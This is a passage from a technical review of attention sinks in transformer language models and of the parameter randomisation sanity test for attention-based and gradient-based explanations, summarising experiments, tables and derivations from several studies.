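Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score after scaling. If a head gives four visible tokens a score of −5 each, the ordinary softmax assigns each of them a weight of 0.25. With 1 added to the denominator, the four weights sum to only 0.026, so the head can give almost no weight to any of the tokens. The change is equivalent to adding an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of 0.

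Kaul and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models that differed only in their softmax. With the ordinary softmax, the first token received the largest weight in 53 per cent of all pairs of querying position and head, and it received 46 per cent of all attention. With the modified softmax, these figures fell to 2 and 4 per cent, and performance did not suffer. In the publicly released GPT2-Medium, which trained for longer, the first token receives the largest weight in 76 per cent of pairs.

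Gu and colleagues got a similar result by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The sink rate in their small model fell from 18.2 to 0.4 per cent. It rose to 30.2 per cent when they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so the drop came from no longer forcing the weights to add up to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, the sigmoid lowered the rate from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, while the prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

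They also tested whether a head prefers a token that contributes little. They gave every head an extra learned key with a fixed value vector and varied the length of that vector.

| Length of the extra value vector | Sink rate on the extra key (%) | Sink rate on the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 25.9 |

The extra key replaced the first token as the sink as long as it added little to the output. Once its value vector became long, the sink returned to the first token, whose value vectors the model could learn to keep short. This is stronger evidence than the measurements in LLaMA3-8B, because the experiment changed the key's contribution to the output and the attention moved in response.

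A built-in sink doesn't always displace the first token, though. Xiao and colleagues had earlier trained a 160-million-parameter model with the same modified softmax. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in its memory, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 29,214. It fell to 19.9 when they also kept the first token, so the model still depended on that token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that an explicit learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The requirement that attention weights sum to 1 is probably a major cause of sinks, but these results suggest that removing it doesn't always stop the model from using the first token as one.

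### Position, start token or both

Many models, including Llama and Mistral, place a special start token before every text, but Qwen and Pythia models don't. Researchers disagree about whether the sink depends on this token or on the first position.

Xiao and colleagues favoured the explanation that models attend to the first tokens because of their position rather than their content. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a memory of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the memory held only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

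Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) concluded in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the sink follows the start token. They moved that token eight places to the right, and for each position they recorded the average attention from the head that attended to it most. The start token's new position scored 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. But the first position in Llama still scored 0.59, so some heads continued to attend to it.

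Ruscio and colleagues also report that replacing the start token with an uncommon word lowered the first position's score in the Llama model to below 0.05. This seems to conflict with a result from Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, who removed the start token from the same model and still found a sink rate of 79 per cent. The difference may depend on the layer, because Peng, Li and colleagues' figures imply that removing the token cut the rate from about 82 per cent to zero in the first two of the 16 layers but hardly changed it in the others. Ruscio and colleagues don't state which layer their low score comes from, and it may be one of those two.

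In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped the start token with the 16th token and measured sink rates at both positions. They also tested texts without a start token.

| Model | First position, normal text | First position, after the swap | 16th position, after the swap | First position, no start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93 | 92 | 76 | 93 |
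| Llama-3.2-3B | 99 | 89 | 43 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 17 | 64 | 3 |

In the two Llama models, either the start token or the first position is enough to produce a sink. After the swap, at least two-thirds of Llama-2's heads must have given both positions average attention above 0.3, since the two rates add up to 168 per cent. Mistral's sink depends almost entirely on the start token. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model's sliding window, which prevents most tokens in a long text from attending to the first position. They also found that removing the start token nearly eliminated Mistral's sink but slightly improved its predictions, lowering the loss from 2.44 to 2.39, so a model can do without a sink on the first token.

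### How a model recognises the first position

Later heads can identify the first position only if some property distinguishes it, and RoPE does not seem to supply that property. Kiya and colleagues rotated the first token's keys as if the token stood at a random later position, and the sink rate changed by less than three percentage points in four of their five models. In the fifth, Mistral, which had almost no sink without its start token, the rate rose from 3 to 15 per cent.

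A more likely cause is that the first position can attend only to itself, so it receives its own value vector unmixed with any others. When Kiya and colleagues imposed the same restriction on the 16th position, in texts without a start token, that position's sink rate rose from below 1 per cent to 84 per cent in Llama-2, 74 in Llama-3.2-3B, 51 in Qwen2-7B and 47 in Pythia-1B. In Mistral it rose only from 4 to 15 per cent.

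Peng and colleagues describe how a model can exploit this. Averaging different vectors usually produces a shorter one, because their differences partly cancel. If the value vectors have length 1 and the average dot product between two different ones is *α*², the expected squared length of a head's weighted sum at position *i* is

$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^2.$$

At the first position, the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. With uniform attention at position 64, the sum of squared weights is 1/64, so the result is slightly more than *α*². In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward layers then amplify the difference. Within two layers, the vector at the first position becomes very long and points in nearly the same direction for every text. Later heads can learn queries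 that match this direction.

This explains the choice of the first token better than visibility does. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the second token is visible from 999 positions, yet it rarely becomes the sink. But a sink can also form without an unmixed vector. Kaul and colleagues trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to each other, so none of them had to attend only to itself. A sink still formed, on the fifth token. Their GPT-2 model presumably used its position vectors to identify that token. Models seem able to learn to use whatever consistent mark is available, whether a start token, a position vector or an unmixed value.

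### Whether sinks begin before training

The difference between the first position and the others exists as soon as a model has random parameters. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, propose that it seeds the sink. In an untrained model, attention is nearly uniform and the value vectors are nearly uncorrelated, so the attention output at position *i* is an average of *i* unrelated vectors:

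$$o_i\approx\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(o_i)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{i}$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of a single value vector's entries. This formula is the *α* = 0 case of the previous one. The standard deviation at position 64 is one eighth of its value at the first position, and simulations with a random attention layer closely match the predicted curve. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference leads the model to attend more to the first token early in training.

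To test the idea, they trained 12-layer models, each with one of two corrections. The first multiplied the attention output at position *i* by √*i*, and the second by √(*i*/*T*), where *T* is the maximum text length of 2,048. The first lowered the sink rate considerably, and the second brought it close to zero. Prediction quality stayed similar. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21.95 with the first correction and 21.02 with the second, compared with 21.33 for the unmodified model.

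The experiment shows that the size of the attention output affects whether a sink forms, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting conditions, because both corrections stayed in place throughout training. Both also equalise the variances at the start equally well, so both should have removed the sink if only the starting variances mattered. The second correction shrinks the first position's attention output to about 2 per cent of its normal size, which may simply deprive the feed-forward layers of the signal that Peng and colleagues describe. A better test would apply the correction for only the first few thousand steps and then remove it.

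### A large weight with a small contribution

For someone reading a heat-map, the short value vectors matter more than the origin of the sink. Suppose that a head at the second position of "The cat" produces these numbers, leaving the output projection aside:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| cat | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

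The heat-map gives "The" nine times the weight of "cat", but "cat" contributes a vector more than twice as long.

The weight on a sink still matters because it limits the weight left for other tokens. Without "The", the head would have to give "cat" a weight of 1, and the contribution from "cat" would grow from 0.40 to 4.0. This is why deleting a sink can badly damage a model's output even though the sink itself adds little. In the experiment with the book, removing the first tokens from memory severely damaged the output, but replacing them with line breaks did almost no harm. The first token could therefore appear extremely important or irrelevant in an ablation study, depending on whether the study deletes or replaces it.

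Attention rollout makes the problem worse because sinks speed up its collapse onto the first token. Suppose each later position gives that token 80 per cent of its attention, averaged across heads, in every layer. With the usual equal weighting of attention and the residual connection, rollout assigns the first token 99.4 per cent after ten layers, compared with 87.4 per cent under uniform attention in the earlier four-token example. Researchers often remove the sink before reading such a map.

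Some researchers think sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. In a causal transformer, the mask strictly limits what the first token can encode, because its vector can't contain anything about later tokens. Ruscio and colleagues ran two models on eight different texts with the same start token and found no variation in the first token's vector at any layer they measured. But in Qwen, which has no start token, two heads that attended strongly to the first position passed on information about which token was there.

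Sinks can also form on later tokens, such as full stops, line breaks or uninformative image patches. The vector at such a position may hold information from everything before it, so a large weight there could reflect a real contribution.

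## The parameter randomisation test and its limits

The parameter randomisation test replaces a model's trained parameters with random ones and recomputes the explanation for the same input. If the two explanations match for many inputs and many random draws, they depend only on the input and the architecture, so they can't show why the trained model continues a sentence sensibly while the random one produces nonsense.

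### The original test on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues randomised their networks in three ways. In full randomisation, they replaced all the parameters at once. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layers one after another, from the output layer to the input layer, and computed a new map after each step. The cascade took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they replaced one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. An overview by DFKI, a German AI research centre, also lists the reverse cascade, from the input layer upwards.

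The methods under test gave very different results.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in the pixel on the class score | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Activity in the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | The map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, but without the negative values on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |
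| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | The map looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between them | The map looks similar, but the signs change |

One network had learned to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map for this network as for one with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had been trained.

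Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients look stable partly because the image itself is a factor in every score. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit remains visible. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

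The architecture can also produce a sensible-looking map without training. Adebayo and colleagues showed that gradient maps of a network with a single random filter highlight edges, because the filter responds differently at an edge than in a uniform area. They accept that such a map may reveal something about the architecture, but would use it only where knowing the architecture is enough. The same restriction would apply to an attention map that mostly reproduces the position profile.

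### What counts as a random model

Adebayo and colleagues drew fresh weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform distribution. A researcher could also shuffle the trained values within each matrix, which preserves their sizes, including any extreme values, but destroys their arrangement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe the test as a random permutation of the parameters.

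The choice of random weights matters for attention because their size affects how evenly a head spreads its attention. Suppose the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. After division by √*d<sub>k</sub>*, the scores have a standard deviation of *s*². If *s* is 0.1, a token whose score is one standard deviation above the mean gets only 1.02 times the weight of a token one standard deviation below it, so attention is nearly uniform and gives the position profile. If *s* is 2, it gets about 3,000 times the weight, and attention is sharp and arbitrary. A trained model's attention map could resemble one of these random maps and not the other.

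Researchers must also decide whether to randomise the token embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the input tokens. If the trained embeddings are kept, the model retains some information about which words are similar. A method that multiplies the gradient by the embedding would also still include a learned factor in every score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several of these options on Pythia, a family of decoder-only models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They were studying sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Another language model describes each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A description scores well if the language model can use it to tell which tokens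 activate the feature.

| Version of the model | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Initial values | Initial values |
| Random, embeddings replaced | Noise with the trained mean and variance | Noise with the trained mean and variance |
| Random, embeddings kept | Trained | Noise with the trained mean and variance |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

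In the largest model, the trained version's scores overlapped with those of all three random versions, and only the control was close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. On several other measures, the two versions with matched noise were closer to the trained model than the version from before training was, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights and matched noise preserves the trained size.

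The control suggests why the random versions score so well. Even with random embeddings, a token such as "trainers" has the same vector every time it occurs, so a feature can respond to that token alone, which makes the feature easy to describe. The control removes this consistency. In later layers, the trained model's features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random models' features mostly still responded to one or a few. Training therefore changes the features but has little effect on their average score. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't by itself show that a feature reflects something learned, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

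### How similarity measures disagree

The test also needs a measure of how similar two attributions are. Cosine similarity treats each attribution as a vector and measures how closely the two vectors agree in direction. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens or pixels that the two attributions have in common.

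These measures can contradict each other. The following two maps of a five-token text rank the tokens in exactly opposite orders (the numbers are invented):

$$A=(0.24,\ 0.22,\ 0.20,\ 0.18,\ 0.16),\qquad B=(0.16,\ 0.18,\ 0.20,\ 0.22,\ 0.24).$$

Their rank correlation is −1 and they have different top tokens, but their cosine similarity is 0.96. If two maps have the same mean and the same spread, the cosine is

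$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{1+r\,c^2}{1+c^2},$$

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between the scores and *c* is their standard deviation divided by their mean. When the scores are all positive and vary by only 20 per cent around the mean, unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.96. Attention weights are never negative, so a fairly even attention map will have a high cosine with almost any other fairly even map.

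*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) randomised a small transformer that classifies medical images. The model divides each image into 196 patches and calculates how much each patch supports the predicted class. The comparison covered 28 images.

| Explanation | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own patch scores | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
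| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The model's own patch scores hardly depend on the learned parameters if judged by their cosine of 0.963. However, their top-10% overlap is 0.109, and unrelated rankings would overlap by about 0.10, so the random model's top patches are no closer to the trained model's than chance. Angelakis rightly warns against relying on cosine for smooth maps, but also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, which the table does not support. The Integrated Gradients maps changed most by cosine, yet they kept twice as many top patches as the model's own scores did.

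About five of attention rollout's top 20 patches stayed in the top 20 after randomisation, compared with two expected by chance. This classifier has no causal mask or positional encoding, so position can't explain the overlap. Some patches probably have content that stands out under almost any weights.

In a causal transformer, sinks and position profiles also complicate the comparison. If two maps of a 100-token text both give the first token 0.60 and divide the remaining 0.40 in unrelated ways, their cosine is about 0.99, but their rank correlation is only about 0.03. If both maps fall steadily from the first token to the last, with small bumps at different words, their rank correlation can be close to 1 although only the bumps reflect the words. Comparing the trained model's maps of two unrelated texts of the same length would help. If those maps are as similar as the trained and random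 maps, the measure mostly reflects position.

Whether the scores keep their signs can matter as much as the choice of similarity measure. For example, the scores (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1, but their absolute values have a rank correlation of 1. On the image classifiers, this choice decided the result for Integrated Gradients. The correlation remained high with absolute values, but with the signs kept, it dropped to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers.

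### Text classifiers in 2021

Two early studies of text classifiers reached apparently opposite conclusions. Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used BERT and three similar encoders on four classification tasks. For each text, they took the highest-scoring quarter of tokens from each of two models and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 100, where unrelated rankings would score about 14.

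| Method | Two trained models | A trained and an "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

By this measure, a trained model's gradient map was as close to the "untrained" model's map as to another trained model's. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the encoder. The encoder kept its trained weights, so the high overlap doesn't show that gradients ignore what a model has learned. KernelSHAP, which hides different combinations of tokens and measures how the output changes, was much more sensitive even to this partial randomisation.

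Zafar and colleagues also found that removing the highest-scoring tokens changed the "untrained" model's prediction sooner than removing random ones, and they counted this as a second failure. That seems mistaken, because a model with random top layers still responds more strongly to some tokens than to others, and a faithful method should find those tokens. The result does support their advice to compare faithfulness scores with those from an untrained model, since a better-than-random score doesn't show that the explanation reflects anything learned.

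In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that text explanations were very sensitive to randomisation. They applied a full cascade to a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The median cosine similarity between the Integrated Gradients explanations before and after randomisation was close to zero from the first step, which randomised only the classifier on top. On images, Integrated Gradients explanations kept much of their visible structure, mainly because the method multiplies by the input.

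The amount of randomisation therefore can't explain the disagreement. A more likely cause is how the studies combined a token's scores, one for each entry of its embedding, into a single number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added them up, so positive and negative scores could cancel and a change of sign affected the total. Zafar and colleagues took the length of the vector of scores, which ignores sign, so a token to which the encoder is very sensitive can score highly both before and after a change in the classifier. The choice of similarity measure may have contributed too, but cosine is less misleading here than for attention because the summed scores can be negative.

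Neither study tested attention-based explanations or a model with a causal mask, so neither result carries over to attention in decoder-only models.

### When a faithful explanation should stay the same

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of evidence. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both do badly in the randomisation test. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Yet when Binder and colleagues blurred the parts of an image that each method marked as important, the regions marked by these two methods mattered more to the prediction than those marked by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

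One reason for the conflict is that the test rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues used, among other measures, the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is the covariance of the two patches, *σ<sub>A</sub>*² and *σ<sub>B</sub>*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. A program that ignored the model and drew a new random map each time would pass with an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success in the test.

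Another reason is that a partly randomised network can behave much as it did before. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with residual connections. The scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the residual connection carried the old information past the random layer. Around such a layer, the network is approximately

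$$f(x;\theta_R)\approx A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where *θ<sub>R</sub>* stands for the random parameters and *B* for the part that bypasses them. A faithful explanation should keep the part due to *B*. LRP can separate the two parts, and only the part that ran through the random weights changed much. The whole map barely changed, which seems to be the right answer for this network.

Strong activations also tend to survive random layers above them. Binder and colleagues considered a neuron with random weights and two equal-sized groups of inputs, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. A region that strongly activates the trained lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output of the random upper layers. Randomising from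 the input upwards would remove these trained activations first.

These objections mainly concern cascades from the top and changes to single layers. Full randomisation leaves no trained layers, although the researcher may keep the trained embeddings. Even after full randomisation, the architecture can make a trained and a random model behave alike. Chowdhury found that the output of a 24-layer decoder-only model responded most strongly to tokens at the beginning and end of the text, both before and after training. Faithful maps of the two models should share that pattern, at least on average. A shared pattern is a problem when it is much stronger in the maps than in the models' behaviour, or when it hides the effect of the words.

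Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects an explanation, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. This limit seems sensible because an explanation can pass by being either faithful or noisy. It can fail because it ignores the parameters, because the models really do behave alike, or because the similarity measure misses the change. To tell these causes of failure apart, researchers can compare the models' outputs as well as their explanations and use more than one similarity measure. If a method's maps stay the same under full randomisation on every reasonable measure, while the model's response to individual tokens changes, neither similar model behaviour nor a poor measure can explain the failure.

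### Different seeds are a different comparison

Comparing explanations across training seeds tests something different from parameter randomisation. A seed sets the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, and two models that differ only in their seeds have both learned the task. If both give the same answer for the same reasons, their explanations should agree. In the randomisation test, agreement between the explanations before and after randomisation is a warning sign. A method that always gave the same map would therefore appear stable across seeds but fail the randomisation test.

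Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of an encoder with different seeds for each task and explained their predictions with LRP. They kept the copies that performed equally well and the texts on which those copies agreed. For each text, they correlated every copy's explanation with the average of the other copies' explanations. The mean of these correlations is 1 if the explanations agree perfectly and about 0 if they are random.

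In the simplest task, the models had to distinguish ten-word sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable and concentrated on the name. Shuffling the words made them slightly less stable. When a random word replaced "James", the models could recognise that class only by the absence of "John", and the mean correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. All the models still classified every test sentence correctly.

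Even a correlation of 0.7 is surprisingly high for texts that contain no decisive word. Loncour and colleagues noticed that words at the beginning and end of the sentence, and around the replaced word, tended to receive more relevance. If LRP assigns more relevance to those positions in every copy of the model, the copies' explanations will correlate whether or not the models relied on the same evidence. Position can therefore make explanations stable across seeds, just as it can make a trained model's explanations similar to those of a random model.

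Stability also varied between real tasks. The explanations agreed more closely for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for those that separated news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts contain more words that indicate the class, although the texts also differed in length and language. A news article can contain several clues to its class, and equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so low stability isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation method.

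## What happens to attention-based explanations when a decoder-only model is randomised

No published study appears to have run the parameter randomisation test on the attention maps of a decoder-only language model. Dangal and Shakya note that research on attention as an explanation has mostly used encoder classifiers, and the randomisation studies used image classifiers and BERT-style models. Heap and colleagues randomised Pythia, a decoder-only model, but to test sparse autoencoders. The claim that trained and random causal transformers produce nearly the same attention map is therefore a prediction. Theory and some indirect measurements support it for certain maps, especially rollout, and count against it for others.

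### How evenly a random head attends

A random model reproduces the position profile only if its heads attend fairly evenly. How evenly they attend depends on the width of the model and the size of its random weights. Suppose layer normalisation gives every position a vector of *d* entries with variance 1, and the entries of *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Each entry of a query is then a sum of *d* terms with variance *s*², so its variance is *ds*². The same is true of the keys. The dot product adds up *d<sub>k</sub>* products of such entries, and dividing by √*d<sub>k</sub>* makes the head's size cancel out:

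$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)=\frac{d_k\,(ds^2)^2}{d_k}=(ds^2)^2$$

The scores therefore have a standard deviation of *ds*². A common starting value for *s* is 0.02. The table shows the results for three widths, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed and the text is long. "Variation" is the standard deviation of the attention weights in a row divided by their mean.

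| Width *d* | Heads per layer | Standard deviation of scores | Weight of a token one standard deviation above the mean, relative to one below | Variation in one head | Variation after averaging the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 12 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.82 | 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 1.64 | 26 | 3.7 | 0.65 |

At the width of the smallest GPT-2, a random model's average attention differs from uniform attention by only about 9 per cent. At a width of 4,096, which is typical of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attention of a single random head is very uneven, and the average over 32 heads is still noticeably uneven.

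Chowdhury argues that random attention scores shrink to zero as a model gets wider. That doesn't follow from the usual version of the scaling he cites, in which the standard deviation of the initial weights, *s*, is about 1/√*d* for a model of width *d*. The standard deviation of the scores is about *ds*², so it stays near 1 at every width. With *s* fixed at the common value of 0.02, the scores spread out more as the model gets wider. His experiments don't reveal the problem because the models are narrow. Qwen2-0.5B has a width of 896, so its scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 if he used *s* = 0.02.

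Attention in deeper layers may be more even than this calculation suggests. Li and colleagues found that random transformers pull the vectors of different tokens towards a common direction, partly because attention keeps averaging them. If the vectors at two positions have a cosine of *c*, their scores for the same query have a correlation of *c*, and the spread within a row falls to *ds*²√(1 − *c*). A cosine of 0.75 would halve the spread, so a model of width 4,096 would attend as evenly as one of width 2,048. The effect is probably weaker in LLaMA-style models. Li and colleagues traced a strong bias towards certain output tokens to this alignment of vectors. The most common top prediction accounted for 2.6 to 10.2 per cent of random texts in random GPT-2-style models, but less than 0.1 per cent in a small LLaMA-2-style model.

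The choice of random weights can matter more than the width. Noise that matches the size of the trained weights could be larger than the usual starting values. If *s* were 0.05 at a width of 4,096, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 10, and each head would give nearly all its attention to one arbitrary token. Averaged over many random draws, position *i* would still give each visible token about 1/*i*, because no token has an advantage before the weights are drawn. But any single draw would look nothing like the position profile, so researchers should compare the trained map with each random map separately and then average the similarities. Averaging the random maps first would remove their noise and overstate the similarity.

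### Which maps should survive

Whether an attention map survives randomisation depends on how it is built. The table lists predictions for a deep decoder-only model with small random weights, based on the position profiles and what is known about attention sinks.

| Construction | Map of the random model | Expected change from the trained map |
|---|---|---|
| Last row of the last layer, heads averaged | Nearly flat, with some noise | Large |
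| Mean over querying positions | Falls steadily from the first token | Small if trained heads read far back, larger if they mostly read nearby |
| Rollout with the half residual share | Nearly all on the first few tokens | Very small |
| Rollout with a smaller attention share | High at both ends | Moderate |
| Attention times gradient, signs kept | Positive and negative scores at random | Large |

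Rollout is the clearest case. In the earlier four-token calculation with ten layers, rollout put 87.4 per cent of the weight on the first token under uniform attention, which stands in for the randomised model. With a trained model's sink taking 80 per cent of each later row, it put 99.4 per cent there. The cosine similarity of the two maps is 0.99, no matter how the trained model divides the remaining 0.6 per cent. A developer could therefore randomise every parameter and see hardly any difference in the heat-map.

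Lan and colleagues describe the rollout maps of deep decoder-only models as noisy or diffuse. This is consistent with a collapse onto the first token, because researchers often remove that token before they draw the map, and the remaining scores are tiny and carry little information about the text.

The last row of the last layer's attention map should change a great deal, but the change is uninformative because it comes from losing the attention sink, which a trained model forms on almost any text. Suppose a trained model gives the first of 100 tokens 0.90 of its attention and divides the rest evenly, while the random model divides all its attention evenly. The cosine similarity between the two maps is then 0.11, so the explanation easily passes the randomisation test, even though neither map distinguishes between any of the other 99 tokens.

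Weighting attention by gradients should change the result again. In a random model, the gradient of a chosen logit with respect to an attention weight is as likely to be negative as positive. If the explanation keeps the signs, its token ranking should barely correlate with the one from the trained model. The same holds for the gradient multiplied by the token's vector. Binder and colleagues point out, however, that random noise would also pass this randomisation test.

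### Sensitivity before and after training

The closest thing to a direct test is Chowdhury's comparison of trained and untrained models, which used gradients. He took the gradient of the sum of all the logits at the last position and measured its norm at each input token. Across the input, these norms formed a U-shape both before and after training in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2-0.5B, even though GPT-2 and Qwen2 use different positional encodings.

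He also trained a fresh copy of Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps and measured the profile at each step. Sharp peaks appeared within about 50 steps, but the broad U-shape stayed, and the middle of the text became even less influential relative to the last token. One hundred steps on 50 documents is very little training, so the experiment shows only how quickly learned peaks can appear on top of the positional pattern.

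Given these results, gradient methods compare less favourably than one might expect. An explanation that uses the length of the gradient would show the U-shape in both the trained and the random model, so part of it would also survive randomisation. Unlike the collapse in plain rollout, this part reflects a real similarity between the models.

Chowdhury reports a correlation of 0.99 between his formula and the untrained Qwen2-0.5B, but none between a trained and a random model. He also cites rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between the profiles that Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted and those of trained models. If both studies had used the same predicted curve and the same model, these figures would imply a rank correlation of at least 0.80 between the trained and random profiles. This is only a rough indication, since the studies used different curves, models and text lengths. Both also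 averaged over many texts, which removes most of the effect of individual words, so a heat-map of one text should match the random model less closely.

### Transformers without a causal mask

Attention-based explanations seem to do better in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method called DAAM and reports that it passes the randomisation test. DAAM multiplies the attention that a special classification token gives to each patch by the patch's value vector. It then weights each entry of the result by how much that entry raises the chosen class's score, ignores entries that lower the score, and adds up the maps from all the layers.

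Liao and colleagues tested DAAM on DeiT-small, an image classifier with 12 layers. They randomised the linear layers of its attention modules in stages, starting with the top layer, and the maps visibly degraded. This is fairly weak evidence, because they judged a few example images by eye without similarity scores, and a map that turns into noise looks "destroyed" whether or not the original was faithful.

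The contrast with decoder-only models still makes sense because a vision transformer has no causal mask. DeiT-small divides an image into 196 patches and adds a classification token. Under uniform attention, each of the 197 tokens gives every token a weight of 1/197. Multiplying such matrices gives the same matrix, so adding layers doesn't favour any patch. Randomisation removes the learned pattern without replacing it with a position profile.

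DAAM also uses value vectors and class scores, so its success could come from those rather than from the absence of a causal mask. But plain rollout also changed when Angelakis randomised a small vision transformer. The rank correlation was 0.158, far below what the position profile should produce in a causal model. This suggests that the mask matters more than the use of attention weights, although that model was very different from a language model. Running plain rollout on DeiT-small and a version of DAAM on GPT-2 would distinguish between the two explanations.

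Text encoders have no causal mask either. In *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (Bogaert, 2025), retraining CamemBERT, a French version of BERT, with another seed changed which words LRP ranked as most relevant. Fully randomising an encoder would probably change its explanations at least as much.

### What a high similarity would show

Even if a decoder-only model's attention map hardly changed after randomisation, the attention weights may still contain something the model has learned. The small example below shows why. The first row of scores is invented, and the second is the position profile for two layers with a half residual share.

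| Map | Data | visualization | em | powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Random model | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

The maps differ only in the order of "Data" and "powers", so their rank correlation is 0.8. "Data" scores highly in the trained model because it acts as a sink, and in the random model because it has more routes to the last position than the two middle tokens do. With only four tokens, two unrelated rankings would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so a real test needs many longer texts.

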